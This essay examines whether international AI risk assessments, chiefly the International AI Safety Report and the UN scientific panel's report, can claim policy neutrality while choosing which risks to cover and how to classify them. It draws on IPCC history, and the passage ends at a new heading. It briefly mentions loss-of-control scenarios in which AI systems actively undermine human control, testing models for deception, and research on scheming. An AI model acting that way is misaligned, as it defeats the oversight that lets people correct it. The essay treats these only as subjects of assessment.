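# Can AI risk assessments stay neutral on policy while choosing what counts as risk?

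## What AI risk reports mean when they say they do not prescribe policy

In an assessment report, appointed experts synthesise existing research for decision-makers. Governments have used such reports for decades on acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, and since 2024 they have had them on artificial intelligence (AI). The two international series on AI are the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain, and the reports of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations set up in 2025. Both deal mainly with general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as those behind today's chatbots. Both come with an assurance that they inform policy without being policy-prescriptive, meaning that they do not tell decision-makers what they should do.

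Experts who write about the risks of AI have to decide which risks to cover, how to group them and how much evidence to ask for, and people who want different policies might well decide differently. Whether the experts can make these decisions and still truthfully say that they do not prescribe policy depends on exactly what they mean by that, and their wording has varied.

### The two bodies and their mandates

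The older series began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries represented there agreed to support a report on the science of "frontier" AI, the most capable models of the day, and the UK, as host, commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. In *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the UK government promised a summary of existing research with a "narrowly defined scope" and no policy or regulatory recommendations. Three months later, in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), it added a separate promise of neutrality, stating that reports "will be neutral on policy issues and will not make policy recommendations".

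Those rules let the Chair make the final decisions on scope, writers and wording. Governments nominate an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts, and members who still disagree with the near-final text can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The interim version, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues), followed in May 2024 and lists 75 contributing experts. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, January 2025), lists 96 experts and an advisory panel with nominees from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

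The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026 and narrowed the focus to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. More than 30 people wrote it. Outside specialists read early drafts. The advisory panel, senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and industry (including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) then read a consolidated draft. The secretariat is partly in the UK's AI Security Institute because the UK government (2025) agreed to keep providing it until the report has a long-term international home.

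The two full editions contain almost the same sentence about recommendations. Bengio states that the 2025 report "does not recommend specific policies". Bengio and colleagues state that their report "does not make specific policy recommendations", and add that neither the report nor its advisory panel endorses any particular regulatory approach. These statements omit the word "neutral", which appeared in the 2024 rules, and add the word "specific".

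In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, calls for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report" a year, with thematic briefs as needed. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN staff may not serve, candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and the mandate excludes military AI. According to the United Nations, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The General Assembly appointed the 40 in February 2026, over objections from the United States, and in March the members elected Bengio and the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

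The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political" and its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The panel had about three months to write the report, its first, which came out in July 2026. Members held one three-day meeting and more than 60 virtual ones. Staff of the United Nations University, who answered to the panel on substance, helped with drafting. Members vouch for a "broad consensus", but none has to endorse every point. Wider consultation with outside experts will follow the report. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund contributed money or help in kind. The UN does not review or approve the findings.

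### Where the formula comes from

That last phrase comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988, describes its reports as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". The UK government credited the IPCC's practice when it announced the guiding principles for the AI report, and Bengio names the IPCC as the inspiration in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The 2024 rules for the International AI Safety Report kept the claim to neutrality, but the General Assembly left it out and asked only for policy relevance without prescription.

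The climate panel did not begin with a settled idea of neutrality either. Its neutrality was partly a settlement between governments that did not trust one another. Târziu (2024) recounts in *What is the IPCC's assessment style and what shaped it?* that the founders gave the panel three tasks, the third of which was to formulate strategies for responding to climate change. Târziu reads this as a request for information about the effects of different strategies, which need not be prescriptive. But the first round of work, from 1988 to 1990, mixed science with debate over the merits of policies. Several developing countries disliked this because Western scientists dominated the field, and they feared that the West would dictate climate policy through the science. In 1990 governments set up a separate committee to negotiate what became the UN climate convention, and the panel moved back towards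 assessment. It had its own rules of procedure by March 1991, and by 1995 its working group on responses had become one on "economic and social dimensions".

In 1983, the US National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, published the best-known statement of the idea that experts should describe a danger and leave the response to others. Its report *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, nicknamed the Red Book, dealt with how agencies regulate toxic substances, at a time when critics accused them of bending the science to suit the regulation they wanted. The report defines risk assessment as establishing whether a substance causes harm, working out how the harm grows with the dose, estimating people's exposure, and combining these into a description of the risk. Risk management comes afterwards, when officials weigh the possible responses against costs,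 law and politics, and pick one.

The Red Book is the classic argument for separating risk assessment from risk management, but the separation it proposed was less strict than people tend to remember. The committee wanted agencies to keep the distinction clear, but it advised against moving assessment into a separate institution. It also acknowledged that assessors keep running into questions that science cannot settle, such as whether a tumour in a rat given an enormous dose tells us anything about a person who takes in a trace. Someone has to pick an assumption, and a cautious one yields a higher estimate of risk, which supports stricter rules. The committee regarded such choices as a kind of policy within the assessment and asked agencies to write guidelines for them in advance.

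### Reasons for making no recommendations

The most practical reason not to prescribe policy is to gain broad support. The advisory panel of the 2025 report included nominees from the United States, China, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the EU, and nobody would expect their governments to agree on how to regulate AI. They can more easily agree on a summary of the evidence. Similarly, when the UN General Assembly adopted its resolution on an AI panel, member states had different concerns. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the developing countries of the Group of 77 and China, stressed sovereignty and full inclusion in shaping AI governance, while Denmark's, speaking for the EU, stressed the panel's scientific independence (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). A panel with the power to recommend policy would have had trouble reassuring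 either side.

Another reason not to prescribe policy is protection from politics. In *Toward institutional neutrality in climate change science*, Burgess argues that American climate science has lost trust partly because the public sees its institutions as politicised, and that there is some truth in this charge. Burgess proposes that institutions take no official position on contested normative questions unrelated to their basic functioning, while individual scientists remain free to do so. That distinction would suit the AI bodies, whose members serve in a personal capacity and often have strong public views. In *The Disconnect Problem, Scientific Authority, and Climate Policy*, the philosophers Matthew Brown and Joyce Havstad argue that a public institution like science has to trade authority against autonomy. On that view, scientists who want their word to settle political questions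 should not expect politicians to leave them alone. Brown and Havstad attribute part of the deadlock over climate policy to a failure to respect this trade-off.

The strongest moral reason for not prescribing policy is that people whom citizens can hold to account should choose it. The United Nations describes reports that "inform rather than dictate policy choices". Elabbar (2023), in *The curatorial view of assessment and the ethics of scientific advice*, calls the underlying idea the principle of decisional autonomy. Under this principle, when a choice in an assessment depends on values, advisers should resolve it so that the people they advise can still decide for themselves. Elabbar finds that philosophical proposals that otherwise seem quite different share this commitment. The launch of the UN report illustrated this division of roles. The panel supplied the evidence, and the Secretary-General,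 António Guterres, told governments "do not wait", as UN News reported in *'The science is here'* (2026).

### Three senses of neutrality

"Neutral" can describe a report's text, the reasoning behind it, or the report's effects once people use it. Much of the dispute over assessment bodies comes from people switching between these meanings.

A report makes no recommendation if none of its sentences tell a government to do something, which a reader can check. It may still discuss policies. For example, it can state that one measure reduces a certain harm more cheaply than another, because this leaves readers to decide whether reducing that harm should be the aim. But some wording is ambiguous. In the United Nations report, the panel calls platforms for dialogue between AI developers, states and scientists "critical" and a UN-based one "one promising option", which is either a description of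 the field or a mild recommendation.

Keeping value judgements out of a report's reasoning is far harder than leaving out policy recommendations. Calling a harm "severe", "dangerous" or "acceptable" compares it with some standard of what matters, and that standard cannot come from measurement. Ressa made a value judgement when she said at the launch that the risks to societies, security and the human species were already "too high", though UN News quotes this as her remark, not as a finding. The panel made a less obvious one in the report itself when it chose to cover only "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks.

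The IPCC has long faced this difficulty. Its 2001 report included a diagram, soon known as the "burning embers", in which colours deepened with rising temperature to show when various impacts would set in. The scientists who drew it wanted to stick to scientific judgement and let policymakers decide what counted as dangerous. A reviewer for the US government still thought it came close to prescribing policy, while other reviewers thought it understated the danger. When the next report was reviewed, an American reviewer again found the chapter too normative, and a German reviewer wanted it to engage more closely with the 2 °C target. Gundersen interviewed IPCC authors for *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?* and found that they uphold the ideal of value-free science, but also hold views about their moral responsibility and about policy relevance that challenge it.

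The most literal meaning of "policy-neutral" is that a report favours no policy in its effects. A report can make no recommendations and still fail this test. Many of the low-emission scenarios in the IPCC's 2014 report relied on growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide, a technique that nobody had proved at the necessary scale. The IPCC did not recommend the technique, but it has appeared increasingly in national policy scenarios since 2015. Critics hold that including it in an authoritative report made it look like a ready option, though it is hard to establish how much the report contributed to its spread.

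Taken literally, though, this standard would rule out any useful report. A finding about whether AI helps novices make biological weapons will strengthen or weaken the case for restricting it, but that does not make the finding biased. A fairer version requires only that authors not favor a policy through their framing choices, which are decisions about scope, categories, evidence or wording that the evidence alone does not settle. Assessments are meant to produce findings that can strengthen the case for one policy over another, but the losing side has a legitimate complaint if the advantage comes from how the authors happened to set up the question.

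### Havstad and Brown on the claim to neutrality

The most direct examination of the IPCC's formula is "Neutrality, Relevance, Prescription, and the IPCC" by Havstad and Brown, announced in Brown (2017). Havstad and Brown ask what each part of the formula could mean and conclude that at least one part, the claim to be policy-neutral, is extremely misleading. They also hold that misunderstandings of the formula have damaged the IPCC's work and image. People who hear "neutral" may expect the IPCC to have no view on whether anything needs doing, and so think it has broken its word when it describes grave consequences and ways to avoid them.

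Havstad and Brown propose reinterpreting the IPCC's claim to neutrality in a way that is defensible as a goal and also fits what the panel does. On this reading, the panel leaves governments to choose among the possible responses, but its reports do convey that the problem calls for action. Havstad and Brown also urge later advisory bodies to choose carefully how they present their aims, because "neutrality" has unfortunate connotations. The General Assembly happened to follow that advice when it left the word out of its wording for the AI panel.

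The International AI Safety Report fits their reading rather well. Bengio and colleagues write that for AI to realise its full potential "risks must be effectively managed", which is a general recommendation, but they decline to say which policies should be used. This kind of neutrality covers only people who want governments to act but disagree about how, and excludes those who think governments should, for now, do nothing new. That limitation matters more for AI than for climate. By 2017 the case for acting on climate change rested on decades of measurement, whereas for several AI risks people still dispute whether to act early on thin evidence or wait. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this dilemma, noting that acting too soon can entrench measures that do not work and that waiting can leave society exposed.

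A report's neutrality among the policy responses it covers does not extend to the responses or risks it leaves out.

### How a report can steer without recommending

Suppose the parents at a primary school ask an engineer to report on the dangers of the road outside and to leave the remedies to them. The engineer counts only collisions in police records, which leaves out near misses and exhaust fumes. This is a scope rule, the stated or unstated criterion for including a risk in a report. The engineer then sorts the collisions under headings. If the headings are "driver error" and "child's error", the parents will probably discuss speeding fines and road-safety lessons, but if they are "the crossing" and "the bend", the parents will probably discuss moving the crossing. Each set of headings is a risk taxonomy, the categories into which a report sorts risks. The engineer has recommended nothing,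 and every figure may be correct, but the choice of headings can still affect which remedies the parents consider.

International assessors make such choices on a vast scale. Elabbar compares them to museum curators, who can show only a fraction of a museum's collection and draw attention to some objects at the expense of others. The IPCC's fifth assessment left out roughly 80 per cent of the peer-reviewed climate research published during its preparation, because authors could not read it all. What they do read is then condensed in six rounds. In the fourth assessment, eight chapters on regional risks became a single table in the summary that policymakers are most likely to see. Elabbar concludes that decisional autonomy gives advisers only limited guidance, and that they should instead ask whether they are distributing knowledge justly, including to people whose needs a report might otherwise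 overlook.

The strongest reason for making no recommendations is that the decision belongs to elected governments. Governments do keep that decision, but they base it on the risks, categories and options that a report presents. AI assessors, like climate assessors, cannot avoid selecting these. Which kind of neutrality can they honestly promise: making no recommendation, making no value judgement, or favouring no policy in effect?

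## How a report's scope decides which risks are examined

Much of the selection of risks for an assessment report happens before the authors read any research. A government or an international body commissions the report and gives the authors a mandate, often only a few sentences about the technology and the report's purpose. The authors turn the mandate into a scope rule and use it to decide which candidate risks to include. Each included risk gets a section with evidence and usually some discussion of what people could do about it. The report doesn't mention the other candidates, so most readers never learn that they were considered.

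A mandate rarely settles which risks a report should examine. Both full editions of the International AI Safety Report rest on the agreement that governments made at Bletchley Park. The 2025 edition covered general-purpose AI because it had advanced especially fast and its risks had been studied less. This left out systems built for a single task, such as software that only ranks job applicants. The 2025 edition also did not attempt to assess AI's benefits fully. The 2026 edition cited the same mandate, but narrowed the scope further and dropped almost half of the risks.

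### From thirteen risks to eight

The 2025 edition has sections on thirteen risks and the 2026 edition on eight. The page counts below are calculated from the two contents lists.

| Risk in the 2025 edition | Pages | Risk in the 2026 edition | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to individuals through fake content | 5 | AI-generated content and criminal activity | 5 |
| Manipulation of public opinion | 5 | Influence and manipulation | 7 |
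| Cyber offence | 7 | Cyberattacks | 7 |
| Biological and chemical attacks | 9 | Biological and chemical risks | 7 |
| Reliability issues | 4 | Reliability challenges | 5 |
| Bias | 8 | No section | – |
| Loss of control | 10 | Loss of control | 8 |
| Labour market risks | 9 | Labour market impacts | 5 |
| Global AI research and development divide | 4 | No section | – |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | 5 | No section | – |
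| Risks to the environment | 11 | No section | – |
| Risks to privacy | 5 | No section | – |
| Risks of copyright infringement | 5 | No section | – |
| No section | – | Risks to human autonomy | 7 |

The later edition keeps seven risks under similar names, drops six, and adds human autonomy. In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the scope is narrower than before and that the earlier edition covered "issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". They do not mention the other two dropped risks, market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research and development.

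Two sections of the 2025 edition that are of particular interest to poorer countries are missing from both the 2026 edition and its footnote. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, India's minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, lists concentration of power among the challenges the report reviews. He also calls fair access to computing power and data essential for India and the Global South. The missing sections were the ones that came closest to these concerns in 2025.

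The six dropped risks took up about 38 of the 87 pages on individual risks in 2025. One of them, the environment, had the longest section, a page longer than the one on loss of control. The seven risks that stayed also got less space, going from about 49 pages in 2025 to 44 in 2026, although the two editions have different layouts and page counts are a crude measure of depth.

When a report drops a risk, it tends to drop the possible responses to that risk as well. For example, the 2025 edition has a section on technical methods for protecting privacy, and the 2026 contents list has no equivalent. Suppose a minister asks an adviser to use the latest report to decide what a small new government unit on AI should work on. The adviser will find evidence that could justify hiring biologists and security testers, but will have to look elsewhere to justify hiring someone who checks chatbots for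 racial bias, and may not think to do so.

### Do the reasons support this rule?

Bengio and colleagues appeal first to the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued after the 2023 summit. The declaration drew attention to particular safety risks at the frontier of AI, including misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity. But as they note, it also recognised effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. It therefore permits a report on either group of concerns or on both, and the 2025 edition had covered both.

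Bengio's foreword also argues that rigorous analysis is "especially valuable" for frontier risks because they are so uncertain. This is a good reason to cover loss of control, where governments have little else to go on, but a weaker reason to leave out the environment. The United Nations report lists AI's environmental effects among the subjects on which its panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, partly because nobody measures them in a standard way across the whole life of a system. A summary is also useful where the evidence is already solid, because a government can act on it straight away.

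The remaining reason is that a narrower report complements the UN panel, which has a wider remit. That depends on what the panel covers, which nobody could know in February 2026, when the General Assembly had only just appointed its members.

The rule that a risk must arise at the frontier of AI capabilities is also not very precise. Market concentration seems to qualify, because only a few companies can afford to train frontier models. Fraud is a less obvious fit, since a criminal can write a convincing scam email without the newest model.

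The list makes more sense if the rule is meant to select risks that grow as models become more capable. A model that is better at hacking or persuasion is more dangerous if misused, and one that can do more office work threatens more jobs. Emissions, by contrast, depend on how much computing companies use, copyright disputes depend on what they train their models on, and market concentration depends on the cost of entering the business. Privacy is still an awkward case, because a more capable model can probably infer more about a person from scattered data.

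On this reading the rule is reasonable, but so are several others. A rule based on the number of people already harmed would probably bring bias back into the report's scope and exclude biological weapons. A rule based on the worst conceivable outcome would keep biological weapons and might exclude unreliable chatbots. In explaining their focus, Bengio and colleagues mention "extensive consultation" but do not compare their rule with alternatives like these, so their reasons show that it is permissible but not that it is better.

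The wider scope of the 2025 edition was not neutral either. Bengio put copyright infringement in the same chapter as biological attacks and gave each a section. Someone who thinks governments should concentrate on preventing catastrophes could fairly complain that this made very unequal dangers look comparable. That person had more reason to be happy with the 2026 edition, while people who cared most about discrimination had more reason to be happy with the 2025 one.

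The report's narrow scope limits how well it can serve its stated purpose. Its authors write that governments wanted a clear understanding of the risks so that institutions could "act in proportion to their severity and likelihood". The 2026 edition can help a government compare the eight risks it examines, but not decide whether loss of control deserves more money than discrimination, because it examines only one of those two.

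### What the UN panel leaves out

In Resolution 79/325, the General Assembly confined the UN panel's activities to "the non-military domain". The panel cites this limit as its reason for not addressing military applications of AI or lethal autonomous weapons, which can attack targets without a human choosing them.

Besides weapons that contain AI, the panel takes the exclusion to cover malicious use of chemical and biological technologies in the military domain. Its list of gaps in the evidence therefore refers to misuse by "non-State actors". A model that can explain how to make a virus more dangerous is within the panel's scope if a terrorist group uses it, but outside if an army does. This omission matters because states generally have better laboratories than terrorists. It also favours some policies over others, because such a report gives governments evidence for restricting what private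 citizens can get from AI models but not for restraining their own armed forces.

Readers can see where this limit comes from and who is responsible for it, but they will find it harder to explain the panel's choice among the remaining subjects. The panel states in its executive summary that it focuses on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, but it doesn't explain there or in the section on its mandate what makes a risk pressing. The criterion could be the number of people harmed so far, the number exposed, the worst possible outcome, or how soon it will be too late to prevent the harm.

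These standards would produce different reports. The panel describes severe mental health incidents, including documented deaths, that researchers have linked to chatbots' tendency to agree with their users, as well as possible "catastrophic outcomes" as capabilities improve faster than methods for managing the risks. A report that ranked risks by deaths so far would start with the chatbots, while one that ranked them by the worst case would start with the lack of reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems. Since the panel covers both, neither standard alone explains which risks it chose.

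Without a criterion, omissions are also hard to interpret. The panel mentions copyright only in passing, for instance when it lists legal clarity on copyrighted training data among the conditions that attract private investment. Its members may consider copyright less pressing than the environment or child safety, or they may have run out of time. The selection may also change, since the panel plans separate briefs on the environment, child safety and other subjects, and "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States".

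The panel also differs from the International AI Safety Report in covering AI's benefits alongside its risks, and this difference matters for policy. It reports, for example, that AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Readers need to know about both benefits and risks to weigh the harms a restriction on AI might prevent against the benefits it might block. A report confined to risks can still be honest, and Bengio and colleagues do acknowledge that AI has significant benefits. But if a government used such a report as its only evidence, the case for restrictions would look stronger than it should.

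### Governments that set the scope themselves

Sometimes a government picks the topics of a risk document directly. In January 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the *AI Risk Management Framework*, voluntary guidance that helps organisations manage the risks of AI. Although the framework is not an assessment report, NIST also had to decide what counts as a risk. According to the framework, the agency developed it through a "consensus-driven, open, transparent, and collaborative process", with public drafts and several workshops.

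In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, reproduced by the policy archive AGORA in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), instructed NIST to remove all references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The plan justifies this on free speech grounds and calls for the AI that the government buys to reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". These reasons are based on values, and the passage offers no evidence that misinformation or climate change has become less of a problem.

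The administration is still interested in whether AI misleads people. In the same list of actions, it asks a centre within NIST to test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. The plan therefore removes "misinformation" from the framework while calling for research on a related problem in foreign developers' models. Both decisions are about scope, and together they make restrictions on Chinese models easier to justify than duties on American companies.

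NIST has been slow to carry out the instruction. In August 2026, more than a year after it was issued, a notice on NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) still described the revision as in progress. In July the online text still contained the original advice that organisations prioritise "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" when they deal with AI risks. On 30 September 2026 NIST updated its main AI page, now called *Super intelligence* (2017), which still lists the framework under its old name. Even a finished revision may not remove everything that people associate with these topics, because the 2023 framework lists having "harmful biases managed" as a characteristic of trustworthy AI, and the instruction does not mention bias by name.

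Britain made a similar choice in February 2025, when the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute provides part of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, which uses the new name in its 2026 edition. That edition also lacks the section on bias that appeared in 2025. This does not show that the government was responsible. Bengio and colleagues state that the writing team had full discretion over the content, and they dropped the environment and copyright too, which the British announcement did not concern. Still, readers cannot rule out that the government influenced the change.

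Elected governments are entitled to make choices like these, and they made them in public, so voters can see who decided and elect someone else. A political choice of topics is more troubling when readers mistake it for a scientific one. A company using a revised NIST framework in 2028 may not know about the Action Plan, and may assume that experts examined misinformation and found it unimportant.

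### Priorities inherited from research

Authors can also leave out a risk without deciding to. They summarise existing research, so they depend on what researchers, funders and conferences have considered worth studying. The United Nations panel acknowledges that most of the economic evidence on AI concerns the United States, Europe, uses of AI in English and digital tasks that are easy to measure. It warns that policy based on this evidence may not fit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live.

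Silva (2026) tried to measure such priorities within AI research in *Whose Safety?*, a paper written with Serena Oduro of the institute Data & Society. *Whose Safety?* openly argues that AI cannot be safe while racism against Black people goes unaddressed, but its data are also of interest to people who reject that argument. Silva collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Seven are large conferences on machine learning or language processing, and three are small ones on AI ethics.

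A language model then sorted the papers by main subject. Papers on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems counted as safety research, and papers on harms AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy, counted as ethics research. A more detailed pass removed papers in which the subject was only a side issue, leaving 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics.

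Safety research grew from 0.5 per cent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. It overtook ethics, which stayed between 5 and 7 per cent. The two fields also rely on different evidence:

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract mentions harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Uses automated metrics | 94% | 69% |
| Uses data from participants | 1% | 10% |
| Uses evidence from deployed systems | 1% | 5% |

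Only 8 of the safety papers mention race, and none mentions Black communities. Silva did find 254 papers that focus on race, but more than half appeared at the three ethics conferences, which publish 2.5 per cent of all the papers. Experts who look for evidence under "AI safety" will therefore find a great deal about how models behave in tests, but very little about the people companies use them on.

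Silva concedes that research on race falls under ethics partly by definition, because most work on social bias is classified as ethics from the start. As a check independent of that classification, Silva looked at the wording of the race-focused abstracts and found that only 3 of the 254 describe the harm in terms of safety. The 11 per cent figure also deserves some caution, because a mention of catastrophic risk does not by itself count as a mention of harm to people. A paper about stopping terrorists from starting a pandemic might therefore not qualify, even though a pandemic would harm many people.

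Biological risk and loss of control have two of the longer sections in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, but few of the safety papers in the study focus on these subjects. Only 28 of them, or 1.3 per cent, are mainly about biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, scheming and deception by AI systems, or methods for controlling such systems. Most of the rest are about how models work inside, how to attack them and how to train them to behave. The report therefore did not give each risk space in proportion to the number of conference papers about it.

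On these subjects the authors rely more on other sources, whose producers have their own priorities. Bengio and colleagues cite AI companies' security analyses when summarising the evidence on cyberattacks, and tests that companies ran before releasing their models when summarising the evidence on biological weapons. The UN panel notes that the companies largely design such tests themselves, and that government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. A danger that no company tests for could therefore go unnoticed, even in a report with a wide scope.

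Silva believes that this process is self-reinforcing. Leading developers publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities would make them add safeguards or hold a model back. Most of the frameworks have no such trigger for racial discrimination, although NVIDIA's and Cohere's do cover discrimination in some form. Silva asserts that the triggers influence which tests people build, the tests influence which research gets funded and published, and assessors then summarise that research. Silva does not test this claim, but it is plausible. If it is right, a subject that companies overlooked at the start may look under-researched for years, and assessors may take the shortage of papers as a sign that there is little to worry about.

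Authors can examine a wider range of risks, but doing so takes deliberate effort. Bengio's team, for example, wrote eight pages on bias in 2025. A scope rule that excludes bias removes the reason to make that effort.

### When a division of labour works

One argument for a limited scope is that no report can cover everything well. If the 2026 edition had tried to cover every way AI might do harm, it would have covered most of them badly. Specializing in some risks is not in itself a sign of bias. If one body covers the risks of the most capable models and another covers AI's broader effects on society, governments can read both.

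This reply is a good one when the other body does cover the dropped risks. Of the six that the International AI Safety Report dropped, the United Nations panel's first report covers all but copyright, though unevenly. It is strongest on market concentration and the gap between countries. It reports, for instance, that a single company holds at least 80 per cent of the world market at several steps in the supply chain for advanced AI, and that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. It discusses discrimination and privacy in a number of short passages. It gives the environment only a few, compared with eleven pages in the 2025 safety report, though the planned brief on the subject may make up the difference.

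For the five months between the narrower safety report and the UN panel's report, governments had no current international assessment of the dropped risks from either body. They could still consult the 2025 edition, but AI changes so quickly that a report of that age could mislead. It would have been safer for the authors to wait until the UN panel had shown what it would cover, but they could hardly plan around a report that did not yet exist, and five months is a short gap if the arrangement lasts.

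Dividing risks among assessments also works better when readers know which risks each one leaves out and where those are covered. Bengio and colleagues refer to the UN panel and mention most of the risks they dropped in a footnote, though a published list of exclusions would go further. But the footnote is on a page about the report's scope and process, before the executive summary. In the summary, they explain that they focus on emerging risks, but then write that "general-purpose AI risks fall into three categories" without adding that they mean the risks they chose to cover. An official who reads only the summary could easily conclude that the list is complete.

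Even two well-coordinated reports cannot give a government with a limited budget the comparison it needs. One can show that cyberattacks are a serious problem and the other that discrimination is, but someone still has to weigh the two against each other. That weighing depends on values, so it may be right to leave it to governments. If so, dividing the risks between reports is a reasonable way to respect governments' authority, provided that both reports reach the same people and receive similar attention.

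The reply fails for military AI. The General Assembly has barred the UN panel from covering it, and neither edition of the International AI Safety Report has a section on it. Governments that rely on the panel's reports and the Safety Report to understand AI's dangers will therefore not see how their own armed forces might add to those dangers.

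## How categories of risk point towards particular responses

After choosing which risks to cover, assessors have to sort them, and most of the categories they use name a cause. A reader who accepts that cause has a rough idea of who is responsible and what that person or company could do differently.

In 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber hit and killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would mean engineers needed to build a better one. But investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Uber's engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make their car look worse than competitors'. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the project. If that pressure was the cause, a better vision system would have changed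 little, and the remedy lies with the legislators and courts that decide what a company risks by neglecting safety.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, use this crash to criticise what was then the usual division of AI's risks into misuse and accidents. Both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. Policymakers then think of punishing culprits, restricting obviously dangerous technology or writing ethical guidelines for engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe want them to consider "structure" as well, meaning the incentives and circumstances that make harm likely whoever is involved. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think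 this helped cause the war, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

Categories also suggest which experts to consult. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, people who worry about misuse look to fields such as biotechnology, where the same knowledge can be used to heal or kill, and people who worry about accidents look to machine learning engineers. Someone who takes structural risks seriously would add historians and social scientists, who study how wars and segregation can happen without anyone necessarily wanting them.

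### The International AI Safety Report's three classes

Both full editions of the International AI Safety Report classify risks in a similar way, with categories for malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. In the 2026 edition, malicious use takes up 26 of the 51 pages on individual risks, malfunctions 13 and systemic risks 12.

Malicious use covers crime with AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. The cause is a person with bad intentions, so the obvious response is to keep dangerous capabilities from that person. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers vet users, close the accounts of criminals and train models to refuse harmful requests. They also mention controls on the materials needed for a biological attack. This reasoning counts against open-weight models, which anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards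 and nobody can recall the model.

Malfunctions include unreliable output and loss of control. The cause is now the AI system, which its developers are best placed to change. For reliability, Bengio and colleagues list mostly technical measures, such as exposing a model to difficult inputs during training, letting it look up facts in a database, and testing it in a closed environment before wider release. They also ask who should be liable when an AI agent causes harm, but they do so under "challenges for policymakers", separately from the mitigations.

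Systemic risks result from the widespread use of highly capable AI across society and the economy. The 2026 edition covers two, the effects on jobs and on human autonomy. These harms can occur without anyone doing anything wrong, so there is no culprit to stop or defect to repair. Possible measures include retraining workers, for which the evidence is mixed, teaching people to use AI well, and "reliance drills" that check whether employees trust it too much. Most of this work falls to governments, schools and employers, although developers could slow deployment or build tools that complement workers. Bengio and colleagues caution that the layered safeguards they describe for accidents and misuse may be less effective against systemic risks.

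The word "systemic" can mislead. In the EU's AI Act it refers to large-scale harm from general-purpose models, and the EU's code of practice lists such risks for developers to assess. A model that could help terrorists make a virus therefore poses a systemic risk under the EU's rules but a malicious-use risk in the Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues point out the difference in a footnote. An official who misses it may associate the word with strict duties on developers, although the measures proposed for the risks the report calls systemic fall mostly on other people.

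Some risks would fit in more than one class. Bengio and colleagues restrict "loss of control" to scenarios in which AI systems actively undermine human control. People could also lose control gradually by handing over too many decisions, but Bengio and colleagues discuss that partly under human autonomy. Someone who reads about the active version will think of testing models for deception, while someone who reads about the gradual one will think of education and reliance drills. Similarly, the 2025 edition listed bias as a malfunction, which suggests correcting the model. A lawyer might instead have listed it as unlawful conduct by the employer or bank that relied on the model.

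Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that competition between AI companies can lead developers to put speed before safety, but they treat this as an obstacle to managing risks and give it no section among the risks. If they had treated it as a cause of harm, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe do with the pressure on Uber's engineers, they would have had more reason to discuss remedies such as agreements between rivals to slow down.

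People also disagree about how much blame each label implies. In an online discussion, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant worries about disasters that nobody intends but that result from negligence, which fall somewhere between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replies that "accident" need not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To Shah, "structural" is the label that suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. If Shah is right, a company facing a lawsuit would prefer its product to be discussed under systemic risks rather than malfunctions.

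### Starting from the people at risk

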